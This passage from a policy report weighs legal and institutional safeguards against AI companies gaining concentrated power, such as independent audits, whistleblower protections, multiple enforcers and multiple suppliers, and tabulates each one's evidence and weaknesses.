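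It would be safer for a legislature or agency to require delays through a public rule that binds every developer. The companies can legally lobby for such a rule together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when it is meant to hurt competitors. The rule would therefore need the same scrutiny as any other that the industry requests.

### How the safeguards compare

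Only the audit scheme has had a randomised test. The evidence for the other safeguards comes from comparisons between countries or companies, or from single cases.

| Safeguard | Link it mainly protects | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors the company neither picks nor pays | Detection | Gujarat: about 80% fewer false readings in a randomised experiment | Few qualified AI auditors, and no agreed way to measure safety |
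| Limits on combining kinds of power | Making the rules | Israel: eight groups sold financial or other businesses | Power moves to new owners, and families restructure |
| Several enforcers who can act alone | Getting a ruling | OpenAI's restructuring: the charity kept control | Depended on OpenAI needing two states not to object |
| Protected reports by insiders | Detection | Employees exposed about one in six corporate frauds studied | Narrow legal cover, and fewer insiders as AI replaces staff |
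| Several suppliers and shared access | Carrying out the ruling | Fighter engines: better terms once there was a rival | Costly, and a government can choose the least scrupulous supplier |
| Companies' own restraints | Depends on the company | Weak: OpenAI's board failed to remove its chief executive in 2023 | Shareholders, directors or staff can undo them |
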